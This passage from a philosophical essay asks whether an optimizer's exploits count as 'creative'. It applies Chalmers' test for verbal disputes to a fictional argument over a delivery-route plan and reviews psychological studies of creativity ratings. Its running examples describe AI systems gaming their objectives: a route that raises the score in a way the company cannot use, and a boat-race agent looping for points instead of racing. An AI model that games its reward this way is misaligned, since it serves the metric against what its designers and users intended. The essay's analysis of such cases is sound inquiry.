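These questions are all worthwhile, and they can be asked without the word "creative". But to show that the original dispute was about more than words, Chalmers requires a disagreement that remains without the word and is also part of that dispute. Roughly, it is part of the dispute if settling it either way would lead reasonable people in the parties' position to agree on the original question.

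Ruth and Sam fail this requirement. Sam would still call this plan uncreative if he became convinced that the search was superb at finding unusual routes, because the company couldn't use the plan. Ruth might still call it creative, because it is new and effective, even if she lost all faith in the search. They do disagree about credit, but they weren't arguing about that when they used the word "creative".

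Two other people could have a substantive dispute about the same plan. If both use "creative" to mean that somebody or something deserves credit, settling the question of credit will settle whether the plan was creative. Chalmers stresses that no sentence is verbal or substantive by itself, because that depends on who is arguing and what they already agree on. The question "Are exploits creative?" can therefore be verbal in one dispute and substantive in another. But anyone who answers "no, by definition" has decided in advance that a solution the designer has no use for can't be creative, whatever else is true of it. That answer is a choice of words, though it may be a sensible one.

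Sam could have a better reason for premise 2. Suppose the company's drivers lose pay for every late parcel, so the depot trick protects their wages. Ruth thinks this gives the plan some value, and Sam replies that only the company's interests count. They can continue *that* argument with the word banned, because it is about what the company owes its drivers. If Sam came to agree with Ruth about the drivers, he might well give up premise 2.

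Chalmers has a variant of the test for questions of the form "What is X?", which he calls the subscript gambit. The parties replace the disputed word with two new ones. Here *creative₁* means new and valuable by the designer's intent, and *creative₂* means new and effective at raising the score. Ruth and Sam can agree at once that the depot plan is creative₂ and not creative₁, and then discuss which kind the company should want more of.

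A verbal question can still matter. If the company offers a bonus for the year's most creative route, money depends on whether the depot plan qualifies. Chalmers makes the same point about laws and contracts, and about words such as "torture", which affect how people regard the things they're applied to. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, observes that calling a dispute merely verbal seems to be a reason to declare it over. The judges of the bonus can't simply declare the question over, and studying the route further won't help them answer it. They need to find out what the people who wrote the rules meant by "creative", or ask for clearer rules.

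The method's one limitation is that it doesn't work for words so basic that the issue can't be stated without them. Chalmers thinks such words are rare, and "creative" is unlikely to be one, since Ruth and Sam still had plenty to say without it. "Deserves" is a better candidate. If they agreed on every fact about the search but disagreed about whether it deserved credit, they might be unable to state their disagreement in other words. The test would then not show whether the dispute was verbal.

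### How people use "creative"

If premise 2 describes ordinary usage, studies of how people judge creativity bear on it. In *Are Creative Ideas Novel and Useful?* (2015), Diedrich, Benedek and colleagues collected responses from 1,500 people to a verbal task and a drawing task. Eighteen judges rated the ideas for novelty, usefulness or creativity. Novelty predicted the creativity ratings much better than usefulness did, and usefulness mattered only among highly novel ideas. Diedrich and colleagues therefore call novelty a first-order criterion of creativity and usefulness a second-order one.

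In *Evaluating Creativity*, Lloyd-Cox, Pickering and Bhattacharya (2022) suspected that usefulness would count for more in judgments of creativity when the problem was real. They asked 121 people to rate 48 unusual uses for a table or a shoe, and ten genuine proposals for reviving declining cities. Participants rated novelty and usefulness first and creativity last. The instructions deliberately didn't explain what "creative" meant, which makes the ratings better evidence of how people ordinarily use the word.

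The table gives the weight of each quality in predicting creativity. A weight of 1 would mean that creativity rises by one standard deviation when the quality does. For Diedrich and colleagues, the weights are the midpoints of the ranges that Lloyd-Cox and colleagues report. The last column applies the weights to an imaginary idea two standard deviations above average in novelty and two below in usefulness.

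| Ideas | Novelty | Usefulness | Predicted creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object uses and drawings (Diedrich and colleagues) | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.98 above average |
| Object uses (Lloyd-Cox and colleagues) | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.80 above average |
| City projects (Lloyd-Cox and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.28 above average |

In each case the new but rather useless idea scores above average for creativity. The raters seem to have treated usefulness as adding to creativity, not as a requirement for it. But usefulness had three times as much weight for city projects as for shoes and tables, and an exploit in a delivery company's software is more like a city project.

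The last column is only a rough guide. It doesn't account for the finding that usefulness matters more among highly novel ideas, such as exploits, so the first figure in particular is probably too high. Few of the ideas are likely to have been as useless as an exploit, because the city proposals came from a competition and Lloyd-Cox and colleagues removed object uses they thought inappropriate. Individuals also differed a great deal. The usefulness weight for object uses averaged only 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.33, though some of that spread is noise.

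The psychologist Robert Weisberg would leave value out of the definition of creativity. As *Criterial Problems* explains, he proposed in 2015 that a product is creative if it is new and somebody produced it intentionally. He thinks judgements of value change too much to be part of a definition. He compares van Gogh, who died poor and unknown, with Ernest Meissonier, a painter who won prizes and prestigious commissions in his lifetime and later faded into relative obscurity. (Csikszentmihalyi concluded instead that van Gogh's creativity began when the judgement of his work changed.) *Criterial Problems* objects that, under Weisberg's definition, anyone could be creative by deliberately composing a pointless new sentence about purple-spotted hedgehogs in the Tower of London.

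*From Explicit to Implicit Theories of Creativity and Back* (Weisberg, Pichot and colleagues, 2021) tested Weisberg's definition against the standard one in three studies, in which 983 participants judged described scenarios. Novelty and intention both affected whether people without special training called something creative, while the role of value was doubtful. This is evidence against premise 1 as a description of ordinary usage, but it doesn't clearly support Weisberg's definition, because the more specific predictions drawn from that definition failed. If intention matters as much as these results suggest, people may also hesitate to call an optimizer's exploit creative because they see no intention behind it, whatever its value.

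Pichot, Forthmann and colleagues, in *Aiming at Creativity and Ending up with a Range from Low-Hanging Fruits*, question the assumption behind all such ratings, that there is a single variable on which one work can be more creative than another. Lloyd-Cox and colleagues note that ratings of novelty and usefulness are often negatively correlated, so the two don't behave like signs of one underlying quality.

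None of this tests premise 2 directly, because a rating of "usefulness" doesn't show whose purpose the rater had in mind. A better experiment would describe the lagoon loop to two groups, telling one that the designers wanted points and the other that they wanted a race. If premise 2 describes ordinary usage, the second group should not call the loop creative.

Even a decisive result would show only what the word means to the people who took part. Chalmers quotes Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby Dick*, who insists that a whale is a fish while admitting that it has lungs and warm blood. A survey of sailors might have supported him, but biologists would still have had good reasons to classify whales with other mammals. If a survey had instead shown that Ishmael was wrong about English, his disagreement with the biologists would still have been about a word. Similarly, "exploits are uncreative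 by definition" could be correct about English without being a discovery about exploits.

### Whether the word has a definition to appeal to

Colton and colleagues don't think a definition can end the argument. They regard creativity as an *essentially contested concept*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie's term for a concept whose proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes". Gallie contrasts "This picture is painted in oils" with "This picture is a work of art". People can disagree about whether the first sentence is true while agreeing on what it means, but if they disagree about the second, they probably also disagree about what art is. On this view, Sam's definition is one more contribution to the dispute and has no authority over Ruth's. Colton and colleagues welcome such disputes because they think they help society to change, and that it would be stultifying if everyone suddenly agreed.

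They may be right, but their evidence, the great number of books about improving, managing and assessing creativity, is thin. There are also a great many books about managing diabetes, and doctors agree quite well on what diabetes is. Stronger evidence would be people continuing to argue after they had separated the senses of the word. If Ruth and Sam can say "creative₁" and "creative₂" and go back to work, their contest was not an essential one. If they still care which sense gets the plain word "creative", they are probably arguing about what their company should admire, and that argument could go on for a long time.

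*Criterial Problems* raises a different doubt, about whether the word "creativity" has necessary and sufficient conditions at all. Researchers have proposed definitions with one, two, three and four criteria but have agreed on none. The paper suggests that people instead compare each case with a typical example, as the psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued for many everyday categories. An unmarried man is a typical bachelor. Zoologists also call young male seals that haven't mated bachelors, but most people don't picture seals when they hear the word. Shakespeare is a typical example of creativity, and a child who works out how to fix a tricycle bell resembles him a little.

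If that is how the word works, premise 1 is false as it stands, because no single feature is required. An exploit might be to creativity what the seal is to bachelors. Suppose typical creative work has four features: it is new, surprising, effective at something, and welcome to whoever asked for it. If each feature counts equally, the lagoon loop is closer to the typical case than an ordinary win in the boat race, because the loop has the first three features and the win has only the last two.

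But if being welcome counts three times as much as each of the others, the ordinary win leads by four to three. So choosing the weights replaces choosing premise 2. *Criterial Problems* concedes that criteria could return in some weaker form, and proposes to take the weights from surveys in which ordinary people list the features of creative things. Those weights would reflect how people use the word "creative", and people like Ruth and Sam could still have reasons to choose different ones.
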